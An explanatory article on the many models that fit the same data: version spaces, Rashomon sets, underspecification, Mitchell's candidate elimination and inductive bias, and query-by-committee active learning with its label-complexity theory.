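# Version spaces, Rashomon sets and the many models that fit the same data

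## How several models can fit the same data

A machine learning program searches a collection of possible rules, or models, for one that matches the data. Usually a great many match equally well, or so nearly equally that there are no grounds for preferring one, but they can give different answers on cases the data do not cover. A *version space*, a term that goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1977, is the set of all rules that agree with every example in the data. A *Rashomon set* is defined more loosely, as the set of all rules that do almost as well as the best one. Its name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title in 2001.

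In bail decisions, medical treatment and loan approvals, the outcome for one person may depend on which of several equally good models an institution happened to select (Parikh 2026, *Why are there many equally good models?*). A similar problem arises with systems that act, such as robots and game-playing programs. A record of successful behaviour may fit several different aims, and those aims may call for different actions in a new situation.

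### Examples, hypotheses and loss

An *example* is an input together with the right output for it, such as a photograph with the word "cat", or a loan application with a note of whether the borrower repaid. A *hypothesis*, or model, is a rule that gives an output for every input, including inputs that aren't in any dataset. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all rules that a learning method can return. It might contain every straight line, every decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) up to a certain size, or every function that a particular neural network can compute.

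*Loss* measures how badly a model fits a set of examples. The simplest version, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for each wrong output and 0 for each right one. Its average over the examples is the share of mistakes, so a model with 97% accuracy has an average loss of 0.03. *Training* searches the class for a hypothesis with low loss on one set of examples, the *training data*.

In one very small hypothesis class, the inputs are cards that each show a number from 0 to 10, and the outputs are "no" and "yes". Each hypothesis is a cut-off *t* between 0 and 10 that gives "yes" to every number at or above *t* and "no" to every number below. The training data contain six cards, with 1, 3 and 4 labeled "no" and 6, 7 and 8 labeled "yes".

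A cut-off of 4 fails because it gives the number 4 a "yes". Cut-offs of 4.1, 5, 5.7 and 6 make no mistakes. A cut-off of 6.1 fails because it gives the number 6 a "no". A cut-off *t* therefore fits exactly when 4 < *t* ≤ 6, and there are infinitely many such cut-offs.

The number 5 is not in the data. Cut-offs up to 5 give it "yes", cut-offs above 5 give it "no", and nothing in the six cards favours either group. The number 9 is missing too, but every fitting cut-off gives it "yes". An input is therefore doubtful when rules that fit the data give it different outputs, not merely when the data omit it. These doubtful inputs form the *disagreement region* of the set, which here is the stretch strictly between 4 and 6. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses cut-off rules to make the point that a learner never makes a mistake if it answers only outside this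 region and declines to answer inside it.

That guarantee holds only if the true rule is in the class. Suppose every "no" card in the data was blue and every "yes" card red, and the learning method can return rules about colour as well as cut-offs. The rule "yes to red, no to blue" now fits all six cards. On a blue 9 it gives "no", while every fitting cut-off gives "yes", so the six cards no longer determine the label. Even six thousand more cards would not distinguish the two kinds of rule if the colours kept matching the numbers, but one correctly labelled blue 9 would.

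### Held-out data, deployment and the random seed

A rule could score perfectly on the training data by storing every example and guessing everywhere else. Developers therefore set aside some examples, called *held-out data*, that play no part in training. The loss on these examples estimates how well the model will do on new cases. *Deployment* is the use of the finished model on real cases.

Held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training data, which limits what they can reveal. If the printer always puts large numbers on red cards, the colour rule passes the held-out check perfectly but fails in deployment on a blue 9. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) addresses this problem. Many models pass the usual checks on training and held-out data but differ on data of another kind, where a feature that was useful in training may become irrelevant or misleading. *Underspecification*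 means that the training procedure does not determine which of these models results.

Randomness in training can also lead to different models from the same data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. The training program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the order of the examples. It may also switch off random parts of the network at each step, a technique called dropout. The *random seed* is the number that determines all these random draws, so reusing it repeats them. A new seed usually produces a different model. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, count the seed among a developer's arbitrary choices, whose effect on the model usually becomes known only after training.

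### The general definition

Perfect fit is a luxury. Change the label of the 8 from "yes" to "no", and no cut-off fits all six cards. The version space is then empty, although the cut-offs above 4 and up to 6 are still the best available, with one mistake in six. A more useful definition measures each hypothesis against the best one in the class. Write *H* for the hypothesis class, *L(h)* for the loss of a hypothesis *h*, and *L\** for the lowest loss that any member of *H* reaches. Then the set of good models is

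$$R(\epsilon)=\{h\in H : L(h)\le L^{*}+\epsilon\}.$$

The *tolerance* ε (epsilon) is how much worse than the best model another model can be and still count as good. With ε = 0.01 and the 0–1 loss, the set contains every model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as a typical tolerance.

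A version space is the special case of a Rashomon set in which the loss must be zero. A hypothesis agrees with every example exactly when its 0–1 loss on them is 0, so if some member of the class fits perfectly, then *L\** = 0 and *R*(0) is the version space. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes the strict condition that guarantees a perfect fit, the *realizable case*, where a rule in the class determines every true label. If no model fits perfectly, the version space is empty, but *R*(0) still contains all the models that tie for the lowest loss.

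The six cards show what the tolerance does. An ε of one sixth allows one mistake more than the best cut-off makes.

| Label of the 8 | Tolerance | Cut-offs in the set | Numbers in dispute | Share of all cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | above 4, up to 6 | between 4 and 6 | 20% |
| yes | 1/6 | above 3, up to 7 | between 3 and 7 | 40% |
| no | 0 | above 4, up to 6 | between 4 and 6 | 20% |
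| no | 1/6 | above 3, up to 7; also above 8 | between 3 and 10 | 60% |

With any tolerance above zero, the members may disagree even about cards in the training data, as they do about the 4 and 6 in the second row. In the last row, one altered label and one permitted extra mistake let in cut-offs above 8, which give "no" to every card in the data, so the members now disagree about the 9 as well. The set has also split into two separate pieces. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, stress that this can happen in general, so a Rashomon set is not always a single neighbourhood around the best model.

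The analyst has to choose the tolerance ε, since the data don't determine it. One reason to allow a tolerance is sampling error. A model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 held-out cases has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a one-point gap between two models can easily be due to chance.

Researchers also differ on where to measure the loss. Semenova and colleagues use the training data, whereas Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use held-out data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds a "true" Rashomon set, based on the expected loss over the whole population that the data come from rather than the loss on a sample. Ganesh and colleagues compare models in pairs, on several measures of performance at once. This is closer to how companies choose models, but model A may be within the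 tolerance of B, and B of C, while A and C are too far apart. Because of these differences, two papers that report on "the Rashomon set" of one dataset may be describing different sets of models.

### Three questions about any such set

For any set of models that fit the same data, we can ask how large the set is, how its models differ, and which one a training run returns.

In a finite class, the size of a Rashomon set is the number of models in it. A line has infinitely many cut-offs, so researchers compare volumes instead. The *Rashomon ratio*, shown in the last column of the table, is the share of the whole class that lies in the Rashomon set. It depends on the class as much as on the data. If the class allowed cut-offs from 0 to 100, the same cards and fitting rules would give a ratio of 2% instead of 20%. The ratio also depends on what counts as a separate model. If only whole numbers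 ever appear on cards, the infinitely many cut-offs above 4 and up to 6 amount to two rules, one that gives "yes" to the 5 and one that gives it "no".

A large set of models need not contain much disagreement. The infinitely many cut-offs that fit the data disagree only within a narrow range of numbers, whereas the cut-off at 5 and the colour rule are just two hypotheses but disagree on every large blue number. Two models can also give the same output based on different features, a subtler difference that Apicella and colleagues treat separately. On a red 9, the cut-off and the colour rule both give "yes", one because of the number and the other because of the colour.

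All the members fit the data, so the training procedure determines which one a run returns. For example, a program might start from a random cut-off between 0 and 10. If the cut-off gives "yes" to a "no" card, the program raises it a little, and if it gives "no" to a "yes" card, the program lowers it. The program stops at the first cut-off that makes no mistakes. A start at 2 ends just above 4, a start at 9 ends at 6, and a start at 5.3 stays where it is. Across many seeds, about 40% of runs end at the lower edge of the fitting range, 40% at the upper edge, and 20% spread out in between. Half of all runs give the 5 a "yes", and whether a given run does so depends only on the seed.

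So the models that training returns may be an unrepresentative sample of the models that fit. This matters most for neural networks, where computing the full Rashomon set is generally intractable. Apicella and colleagues train one network many times and keep the near-best results, which they call the *empirical Rashomon set*. This set contains only models that the training procedure can reach, so it provides little information about how many others would fit.

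### Underdetermination in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science call this the underdetermination of theory by data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The entry also gives a well-known argument from geometry that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. It cautions that scientists rarely test theories by fitting curves to points, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to science as a whole. Much of machine learning does consist of fitting curves to points, so the argument applies there almost literally.

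Some choices would stay open whatever evidence came in, but others are open only for now. The label of the 5, for example, is open only until someone turns up a 5. Parikh makes a related distinction for models between multiplicity that comes from small samples and noise, which shrinks as data accumulate, and multiplicity that comes from sources such as unrecorded variables, which persists however much data of the same type anyone collects. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected that even theories with identical consequences can differ in support, since one may follow from a broader theory that has evidence of its own. Similarly, someone who knows that the printer chose the colours for decoration has a good reason to reject the colour rule, but that reason comes from outside the six cards.

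### Policies, rewards and goals

The vocabulary also applies, with some changes, to *agents*, which are systems that choose one action after another. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, meaning each situation it can be in. A *reward function* assigns a number to states or actions, which an agent's behaviour can maximise. A *goal* is an outcome that the agent's behaviour tends towards, and a reward function is one exact way to write it down.

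In sequential decision-making, several policies can be optimal for the same objective. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that these policies typically visit different states or take different actions. A single policy can also be optimal under several reward functions. Suppose a robot was rewarded for reaching a certain door, and throughout training that door was both the red one and the nearest one. "Go to the red door" and "go to the nearest door" then fit the robot's record equally well, and they would lead to different behavior only in a room where the nearest door is not red.

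## Version spaces: keeping every rule that fits, from 1977

Tom Mitchell developed version spaces as a doctoral student at Stanford, while working on Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned chemistry rules from the output of a mass spectrometer. This instrument breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. A typical rule described the surroundings in which a chemical bond tends to break. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented a method that finds, without backtracking, every rule consistent with a set of positive examples (where the right answer is "yes") and negative examples (where it is "no").

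A program that keeps one rule at a time may need to backtrack. If its current rule accepts a negative example, the program must tighten the rule, and there are usually several ways to do so. If a later example conflicts with the one it picked, the program must go back, try another and recheck the result against all the earlier examples. Mitchell's method avoids this choice by starting with every rule in the class and, after each new example, deleting the rules that conflict with it. A deleted rule never returns, so there is nothing to undo, and the order of the examples doesn't affect the final set.

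Most classes contain far too many rules to write them all out and cross off the ones that fail. Mitchell instead used a few of the rules that fit to keep track of them all. His 1982 article, *Generalization as Search*, described learning from examples as a search through a space of possible rules, and compared programs by how they searched it.

### The most specific and the most general rules

Suppose every object has a kind (coin or gem), a place (right or left) and a colour (yellow or red), so there are eight possible objects. A rule has a required value for each attribute, or a question mark if any value will do. The rule (coin, right, ?) gives "yes" to coins on the right, whatever their colour, and "no" to everything else. Such rules are *conjunctions*, because an object has to meet all the requirements. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them, plus one rule that gives "no" to every object.

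One rule is *more general than* another if it gives "yes" to every object that the other does, and to at least one more. So (coin, ?, ?) is more general than (coin, right, ?), and (?, ?, ?) is more general than both. Some pairs have no order. For example, neither (coin, ?, ?) nor (?, right, ?) is more general than the other, because only the first gives "yes" to a coin on the left and only the second gives "yes" to a gem on the right.

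Mitchell used this ordering to describe a version space by its two edges. The *specific boundary*, S, contains the fitting rules that have no more specific fitting rule below them. The *general boundary*, G, contains the fitting rules that have no more general fitting rule above them. Write *a* ≤ *b* when *b* gives "yes" to everything that *a* does. Then the version space *V* is

$$V=\{h\in H : s\le h\le g \text{ for some } s\in S \text{ and some } g\in G\}.$$

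A rule fits the data if and only if it lies between a member *s* of S and a member *g* of G. Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his textbook, proves half of this and leaves the rest as an exercise. Any rule *h* between *s* and *g* gives "yes" to all the positive examples because *s* does, and "no" to all the negative examples because *g* does, so *h* fits. For the converse, we can start from any fitting rule and keep moving to a more general one that also fits. In a finite class, this process must end at a member of G. Moving to more specific rules in the same way ends at a member of S.

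In an infinite class, a search for ever more general or more specific rules that fit may never end, so the theorem requires S and G to be well defined. For example, the six numbered cards allowed any cut-off above 4 and up to 6. A lower cut-off is more general because it gives "yes" to more numbers. The most specific cut-off that fits is 6, but there is no most general one, because 4 fails and any cut-off above 4 has a lower one that still fits.

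### Candidate elimination

The *candidate elimination* algorithm updates S and G one example at a time. At the start, S contains only the rule that labels everything "no", and G contains only the rule that labels everything "yes". Every rule in the class lies between them.

For a positive example, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Delete from G every rule that gives the example a "no".
2. Replace each rule in S that gives it a "no" with the rules that are just general enough to give it a "yes".
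3. Keep a replacement only if some member of G is at least as general, and delete any member of S that is more general than another member.

For a negative example, the algorithm deletes from S every rule that matches it. It replaces each matching rule in G with the rules that are just specific enough to exclude the example. It keeps a replacement only if some rule in S is at least as specific, and it deletes any rule in G that is more specific than another rule in G.

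The checks against the opposite boundary let the program discard old examples. Any rule at least as general as a member of S accepts all the positive examples so far, and any rule at least as specific as a member of G rejects all the negative ones. The two boundaries therefore keep all the information in the data about which rules fit.

### Seven rules from two examples

Suppose the first object is a yellow coin on the right, and it is a positive example. S becomes (coin, right, yellow), and G stays at (?, ?, ?). For each of the three attributes, a fitting rule can either require the example's value or leave the attribute free, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules remain.

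The second object is a red gem on the left, and it is negative. Only (?, ?, ?) gives it a "yes", so seven rules remain. The minimal ways to tighten (?, ?, ?) so that it excludes the gem are to require a coin, the right-hand side or yellow. All three resulting rules go into G.

| Rule | Objects that get "yes" | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (coin, right, yellow) | yellow coins on the right | S |
| (coin, right, ?) | coins on the right | |
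| (coin, ?, yellow) | yellow coins | |
| (?, right, yellow) | yellow objects on the right | |
| (coin, ?, ?) | coins | G |
| (?, right, ?) | objects on the right | G |
| (?, ?, yellow) | yellow objects | G |

All seven rules give "yes" to a yellow coin on the right and "no" to a red gem on the left, so more examples of these two objects can't remove any of the rules. The rules give different answers for each of the other six objects. For example, three rules give "yes" to a red coin on the right and four give "no", while only one gives "yes" to a red coin on the left.

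To narrow the set further, the algorithm needs an object that matches S on some attributes but not others. If a red coin on the left is positive, the algorithm generalizes S to (coin, ?, ?) and removes the other two rules from G, leaving only "coins". If it is negative, the algorithm has to make (coin, ?, ?) more specific, and the candidates are (coin, right, ?) and (coin, ?, yellow). Each is more specific than a rule already in G, so neither becomes a boundary rule, and the set shrinks only from seven rules to six. How much an example teaches depends on which rules it separates, and the next section covers how to choose examples for that purpose.

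With more varied examples, a version space can settle cases that are not in the data. In Mitchell's textbook chapter, the task is to predict on which days a friend enjoys a water sport, from six attributes such as sky, temperature and wind. There are 96 possible days and 973 distinct rules, and four examples cut the rules down to six. S is "sunny, warm and strong wind", and G contains two rules, "sunny" and "warm". All six rules give "yes" for the eight kinds of day that meet S, and "no" for the 32 that are neither sunny nor warm, so four examples settle 40 of the 96 days. They settle this many because the three positive examples differ in humidity, water and forecast, which leaves S with no conditions on those attributes.

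### Wrong labels, missing rules and a growing boundary

Candidate elimination never restores a rule it has discarded, so a single wrong label can permanently remove the true one. If the true rule among the seven is "coins" but someone records a red coin on the left as negative, "coins" is discarded. A yellow coin on the left, correctly marked positive, then leaves only "yellow coins" and "yellow objects". Both give the same wrong answer, "no", for a red coin on the right. When such a coin is correctly marked positive, both rules are discarded and the version space is empty.

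An empty version space can also result from accurate data. In another of the textbook's examples, three days are alike except for the sky. The sunny and cloudy days are positive and the rainy one is negative. The true rule, "sunny or cloudy", is not a conjunction. Any conjunction that covers both positive days must allow any sky, so it covers the rainy day too. The program can detect that no rule fits, but it can't determine whether the cause is a wrong label or a class of rules that leaves out the true one.

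Researchers worked on both problems. Mitchell's 1979 dissertation extended the method to a fixed number of wrong labels, and Haym Hirsh later dealt with small errors in measured attributes. Michèle Sebag built a separate version space around each positive example and combined their answers, which handles "or" rules and some noise. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed a framework in which the program would extend its own rule language, using several sources of knowledge to suggest changes. Rashomon sets, which came later, tolerate noise by design.

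Even with perfect labels and a suitable class, the boundaries can become too large to store. David Haussler showed in 1988 that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even for conjunctions. Suppose each object has 40 attributes, each with value *a* or *b*. The only positive example has *a* for every attribute. Each of 20 negative examples differs from it in just two attributes, the first in attributes 1 and 2, the next in 3 and 4, and so on. To exclude a negative example, a rule must require *a* in at least one attribute of its pair. The most general rules require *a* in exactly one attribute of each pair, so after 21 examples G contains 2²⁰ rules, more than a million, while S contains one.

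Hirsh found that for some languages a program could do without G. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, proved that efficient reasoning with a version space is possible if and only if there is an efficient algorithm for the *consistency problem*, which is to decide whether any rule in the class fits a given set of examples. For instance, to find out whether all the fitting rules give "yes" to a new object, a program can add the object to the data as a negative example and check whether any rule still fits. If none does, the answer is a unanimous "yes". A program can thus use a version space without storing its members or its boundaries. This extended version spaces to new classes of rules, including halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the attributes with a threshold.

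### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner can avoid missing the true rule by using a class that contains every possible rule, but Mitchell argued that it could then never generalise. For the eight objects there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign "yes" and "no", compared with 28 rules in the original class. After the same two examples, 64 of the 256 still fit. For any of the six objects not yet seen, each fitting rule can be paired with another that differs only in its answer for that object and fits the data equally well. So 32 of the rules give "yes" for that object and 32 give "no".

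Even after seven of the eight objects have labels, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. The learner can be sure of an object's label only by seeing it. Mitchell concluded in the textbook chapter that a learner without prior assumptions "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances."

He called these assumptions the learner's *inductive bias*, and defined it as a minimal set of assertions that, combined with the data, let the learner's answers be deduced. If a program uses candidate elimination and answers only when all remaining rules agree, its bias is only the assertion that the true rule is in the class. A program that only memorises examples has no bias, and can answer only for inputs it has stored. A program that always returns the most specific fitting rule has a stronger bias, because it also assumes that an input is negative unless its other knowledge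 implies otherwise.

A preference for simple rules can break the tie, which depends on counting all 64 rules equally, but that preference is itself a bias. People do reason this way: "coins" looks more credible than "yellow coins on the right and red gems on the right", though both fit. Mitchell's definition of bias covers preferences among rules as well as outright exclusions. He establishes that some bias is necessary, but not which one is right.

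Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measured the strength of a bias by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. A lower dimension means a stronger bias. Cut-off rules have dimension 1, because no cut-off gives "yes" to the lower of two cards and "no" to the higher. The class of all 256 rules has dimension 8, the highest possible for eight objects.

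The number matters because it limits how many examples a learner needs. For a finite class *H*, a simpler calculation gives the idea. Suppose a rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. It survives one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and *m* independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)*ᵐ*. The chance that any such rule survives is therefore at most

$$|H|(1-\epsilon)^m\le |H|e^{-\epsilon m}.$$

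With the 973 rules about water sports and ε = 0.1, after 99 random examples there is a more than 95% chance that every rule left in the version space is right at least 90% of the time. Many rules may still be left. Haussler's theorem gives a similar guarantee for infinite classes of finite VC dimension.

### From yes-or-no rules to whole programs

Candidate elimination had few practical uses, largely because it handled noisy data poorly. Storing all the fitting rules in compact form proved more useful in *programming by demonstration*, where a user performs a task once or twice and the computer works out a program that repeats it. In *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration* (2000), Lau, Domingos and Weld proposed a way to build large version spaces from small ones. Lau's dissertation, *Programming by demonstration*, extends version spaces from Mitchell's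 rules, which sort inputs into "yes" and "no", to functions that turn one complex object into another, such as one state of a text document into the next.

Suppose a user moves the cursor to the word "Total" on line 3 and deletes it. The move could mean "go to line 3" or "go to the next 'Total'", and the deletion could mean "delete five characters" or "delete one word". If 20 versions of the move and 30 of the deletion fit, there are 600 possible programs. Because the editor records the document after each action, the learner can check the two steps separately and store only two lists, with 50 entries in total. A second demonstration on line 9 then rules out "go to line 3" and the 30 programs that include it. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that works this way and could generalise correctly from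 as few as one or two examples.

Microsoft's Flash Fill, introduced in Excel 2013, learns text transformations from examples. Many systems of this kind use version space algebra to represent the programs that fit the examples. Polozov and Gulwani (2015) report in *FlashMeta* that building such a system took one to two person-years. They found that many of the learning algorithms were instances of one general procedure, combined with facts about the operations in each programming language.

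One or two examples usually leave a great many programs that fit, and the user wants only one of them. Some later systems therefore rank the programs with a model trained to predict which one the user intended, or ask the user to clarify. Such a ranking is a bias in Mitchell's sense, and if it is poor, the system can return the wrong program even when the right one is in the set.

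## Query by committee: asking the question that splits the remaining rules, from 1992

Candidate elimination takes examples in whatever order they arrive, and many of them remove no rules. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. This suits tasks where labelling inputs takes much more work than collecting them. A computer can record any amount of speech, for example, but a person has to transcribe it. The number of labels a learner needs to reach a given error rate is its *label complexity*.

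One way to choose is to construct an input and ask for its label, which is called a *membership query*. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, and many of the images their program constructed contained no recognisable character. In *selective sampling*, which David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed in 1990, the learner instead looks through a stream of real, unlabelled inputs and requests labels for only some of them. The simplest filter is to request a label whenever the rules that still fit disagree about the input. But this filter doesn't distinguish an input that would halve the set of rules from one that would probably remove a single rule.

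### Two random rules vote

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed a filter that favours even splits. The learner draws an even number of rules at random from the version space and looks for an input to which half of them give "yes" and half give "no". With a committee of two, the procedure is:

1. Draw an unlabelled input at random.
2. Draw two rules at random from the version space.
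3. If the rules give the input different outputs, request its label and delete every rule that conflicts with it. If they agree, discard the input.
4. Repeat until the two rules have agreed on a long run of inputs.

Suppose a share *F* of the remaining rules gives "yes" for some input. Two rules picked at random then disagree with probability 2*F*(1 − *F*), which is one half when the rules split evenly and about 2% when 99 in 100 agree. The learner therefore tends to request labels that will remove many rules, without having to count them.

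A label's *information gain* measures how much it shrinks the set. A label that halves the set gives one bit, and one that leaves a quarter gives two. Before the answer is known, the expected gain is highest, at one bit, when the question splits the set evenly.

For example, seven rules fit a positive yellow coin on the right and a negative red gem on the left. Six objects have no label yet.

| Object | Rules that give "yes" | Chance that two random rules disagree | Expected gain |
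|---|---|---|---|
| differs from the yellow coin on the right in one attribute | 3 of 7 | 24/49 | 0.99 bits |
| differs from it in two attributes | 1 of 7 | 12/49 | 0.59 bits |
| already labelled | all or none | 0 | 0 |

If all eight objects are equally common, two thirds of the committee's first requests concern an object that differs in one attribute. Such a query tests a single requirement. For example, the label of a red coin on the right shows whether the rule requires yellow. Three such queries, one per attribute, always identify the rule. No method can guarantee this with fewer, because two yes-or-no answers distinguish at most four rules.

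Three queries about objects that differ in two attributes can do much worse. If the true rule is "yellow coins on the right", each answer is "no" and removes one rule, so four rules remain. A learner that picks objects to label at random needs almost 15 labels on average to confirm this rule, because it must come across all three objects that differ in only one attribute. The committee of two never needs more than six labels, because it never asks about the same object twice.

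### Why the number of labels grows so slowly

With cut-off rules, the best strategy is a binary search. Suppose the cards show numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, every cut-off in that range is equally likely, and there are no labels yet. The learner asks about the card showing 5, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. If it ends by picking one of the remaining cut-offs at random, its expected error is one third of the share of the range that remains, or 1/(3 × 2ⁿ) after *n* labels. With random cards the expected error falls more slowly, to 2/(3(*n* + 2)) after *n* labels, because most of them fall where the answer is already certain.

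Binary search brings the expected error below 1% with 6 labels, while labeling random cards takes 65. Getting below 0.1% takes 9 labels with binary search and 665 with random cards. Each extra label in the binary search halves the error, but a learner with random cards needs twice as many labels to halve it.

A query chosen using two random cut-offs rarely falls exactly in the middle of the remaining range. A committee of two therefore gains 0.84 bits per label on average and needs about a fifth more labels than a binary search. Seung and colleagues showed that larger committees gain closer to one bit per label.

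The drawback is a long search through unlabelled cards. When the cut-offs from 4 to 6 remain, a random card separates two randomly chosen cut-offs once in 15 draws on average. When the range has shrunk to a width of 0.2, it takes 150 draws.

Seung and colleagues also studied the *perceptron*, a rule that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with zero. With few labels per weight, the committee did hardly better than choosing queries at random, and its advantage became substantial only with more labels. They calculated this with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

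### The theorem of 1997

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, supplied a proof for the committee of two. They made these assumptions:

- Every label is correct, and some rule in the class produces all of them.
- Nature draws the true rule at random from a probability distribution over the class, called the *prior*, and the learner knows this distribution.
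- The learner can draw rules from the version space according to the prior.
- The class has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension *d*.
- Whatever labels the learner has seen so far, the next query has an expected gain of more than *g* bits, for some fixed *g* above zero.

Then, with probability above 1 − δ, the learner stops with an error below ε, after requesting fewer labels than

$$n_0=\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}.$$

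Here *m*₀ limits how many unlabelled inputs the learner looks at, and it grows roughly as 1/ε. The number of labels depends on the logarithm of *m*₀, so it grows only as log(1/ε). A learner given labels for randomly chosen inputs needs about 1/ε of them.

The theorem establishes the rate, but its constants are loose. For cut-offs, with an error below 1% and 95% confidence, its formulas allow about 490 labels from ten million cards, although a binary search is certain to succeed with seven.

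The proof bounds the information that queries can provide. The information in the labels of *m* random inputs grows only like *d* log *m*, because a learner that has seen many labels can predict most of the next ones. Each query adds about *g* bits, so the information from the queries grows in proportion to their number. But the queried inputs are among the *m* inputs, so their labels can't contain more information than all *m* labels. Queries must therefore become rare, with longer and longer runs of agreement between them.

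The learner can also treat a long run of agreement as a signal to stop. Under the assumptions, the true rule is a random draw from the version space, so the chance that a randomly chosen member gets the next input wrong equals the chance that two random members disagree about it. If the committee has agreed on hundreds of inputs in a row, that chance is probably small.

A learner can gain information from every query without becoming accurate. Suppose red and blue cards are equally common and each have their own cut-off. A learner that constructs its own queries could keep asking about the middle of the remaining red range. It would gain a full bit each time but learn nothing about blue cards, so its expected error would never fall below one sixth. Query by committee avoids this because it takes its inputs from the real stream. As the red range shrinks, the two rules seldom disagree about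 a red card, so most requests are about blue ones.

Freund and colleagues proved that the gain stays above a fixed level for perceptrons when the inputs and the prior are both close to uniform. The learner first needs labels for some randomly drawn inputs to confine the true rule to a cone of directions, and the guaranteed level can fall steeply as the number of weights grows. If the prior understates the probability of any set of rules by at most a factor λ, the learner looks at about λ² times as many inputs, but the number of labels rises only by a term proportional to log λ.

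### Rules that are expensive to find

The assumption about information gain is hard to satisfy, since for some classes no query splits the rules well. Dasgupta (2005) gave a simple example in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Suppose each rule gives "yes" to the numbers in one interval and "no" to all others. Divide the range into 100 narrow intervals, each with 1% of the cards, and suppose the true rule is one of these. A "no" for any card removes only one candidate, so the learner must ask about some 50 intervals to have an even chance of finding the right one. Choosing the cards cleverly brings no real benefit, and the learner again needs about 1/ε labels.

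A wide interval is much easier to learn. If it covers 20% of the cards, labeling random cards finds a "yes" after five tries on average, and two binary searches then locate the edges. Label complexity therefore depends on the true rule as well as on the class.

Dasgupta measured the difficulty with the *splitting index*. To reach an error of ε, the learner has to break up every pair of rules that differ on more than a share ε of inputs, by eliminating at least one rule in the pair. The splitting index ρ is the fraction of any collection of such pairs that a good query is sure to break up, whichever answer comes back. The learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels, and about *d*/ρ are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. For cut-offs ρ is one half, and for the narrow intervals it is only about ε.

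The supply of unlabelled inputs also matters, because good queries may exist but be very rare. Dasgupta proved the upper limit using a method he called "hopelessly intractable", but *Diameter-Based Active Learning* (Tosh and Dasgupta, 2017) later gave an efficient algorithm that achieves it. A simpler, greedy approach always asks the question that splits the remaining rules most evenly. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) had already proved that this approach needs approximately as few labels as any other strategy.

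Hanneke introduced a different measure, the *disagreement coefficient*. Write *B*(*h*\*, *r*) for all the rules that differ from the true rule *h*\* on at most a share *r* of inputs, and DIS for the disagreement region of a set of rules. The coefficient is

$$\theta=\sup_{r>\epsilon}\frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*,r))\big)}{r},$$

the largest ratio, over all distances *r* above ε, between the share of inputs in dispute and the distance itself. For cut-offs, the rules within *r* of the truth disagree only in a band with *r* of the cards on each side, so θ is 2. If the true rule gives "no" to every card, every interval with at most *r* of the cards is within distance *r*. Together these intervals cover the whole range, so θ is 1/ε. For an interval that covers 20% of the cards it is 5.

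The coefficient θ predicts how many labels a simple filter needs if it requests one whenever any two remaining rules disagree. Ignoring smaller factors, the number is about θ*d* log(1/ε). When θ is small, the remaining rules come to agree on most inputs as they get closer to the truth, and the learner can skip those inputs.

In 2008, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argued that people had read the lower limits of about 1/ε labels too pessimistically. They proved that, in the limit of very small errors, active learning helps even in many of the classes with such limits. The intervals example shows a likely reason. The number of labels needed to find a "yes" card in a given interval depends on the interval's width, not on ε, so for a small enough ε it is minor compared with 1/ε. And if the true rule is "always no", a learner that starts with this guess is right from the beginning and needs about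 1/ε labels only to be sure. The result is of little help to someone who has only 50 labels to find a rare disease.

### Wrong labels

In query by committee, as in candidate elimination, one wrong label can permanently eliminate the true rule. Freund and colleagues left open the case of noisy labels. This gap is serious because a learner that asks only about disputed inputs has few other labels to counteract an error.

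*Agnostic* active learning drops the assumption that any rule in the class is perfect. The algorithm A² keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each rule's error rate, and deletes a rule only when its lower estimate is higher than another rule's upper estimate. To come within ε of the best rule's error rate, A² still needs only about log(1/ε) labels for cut-offs, and for perceptrons with uniform inputs, if the noise is small compared with ε. With more noise the saving shrinks. If the best rule errs on a share ν of inputs, the number of labels needed in the worst case grows at least as (ν/ε)², which is 100 when ν is 10% and ε is 1%.

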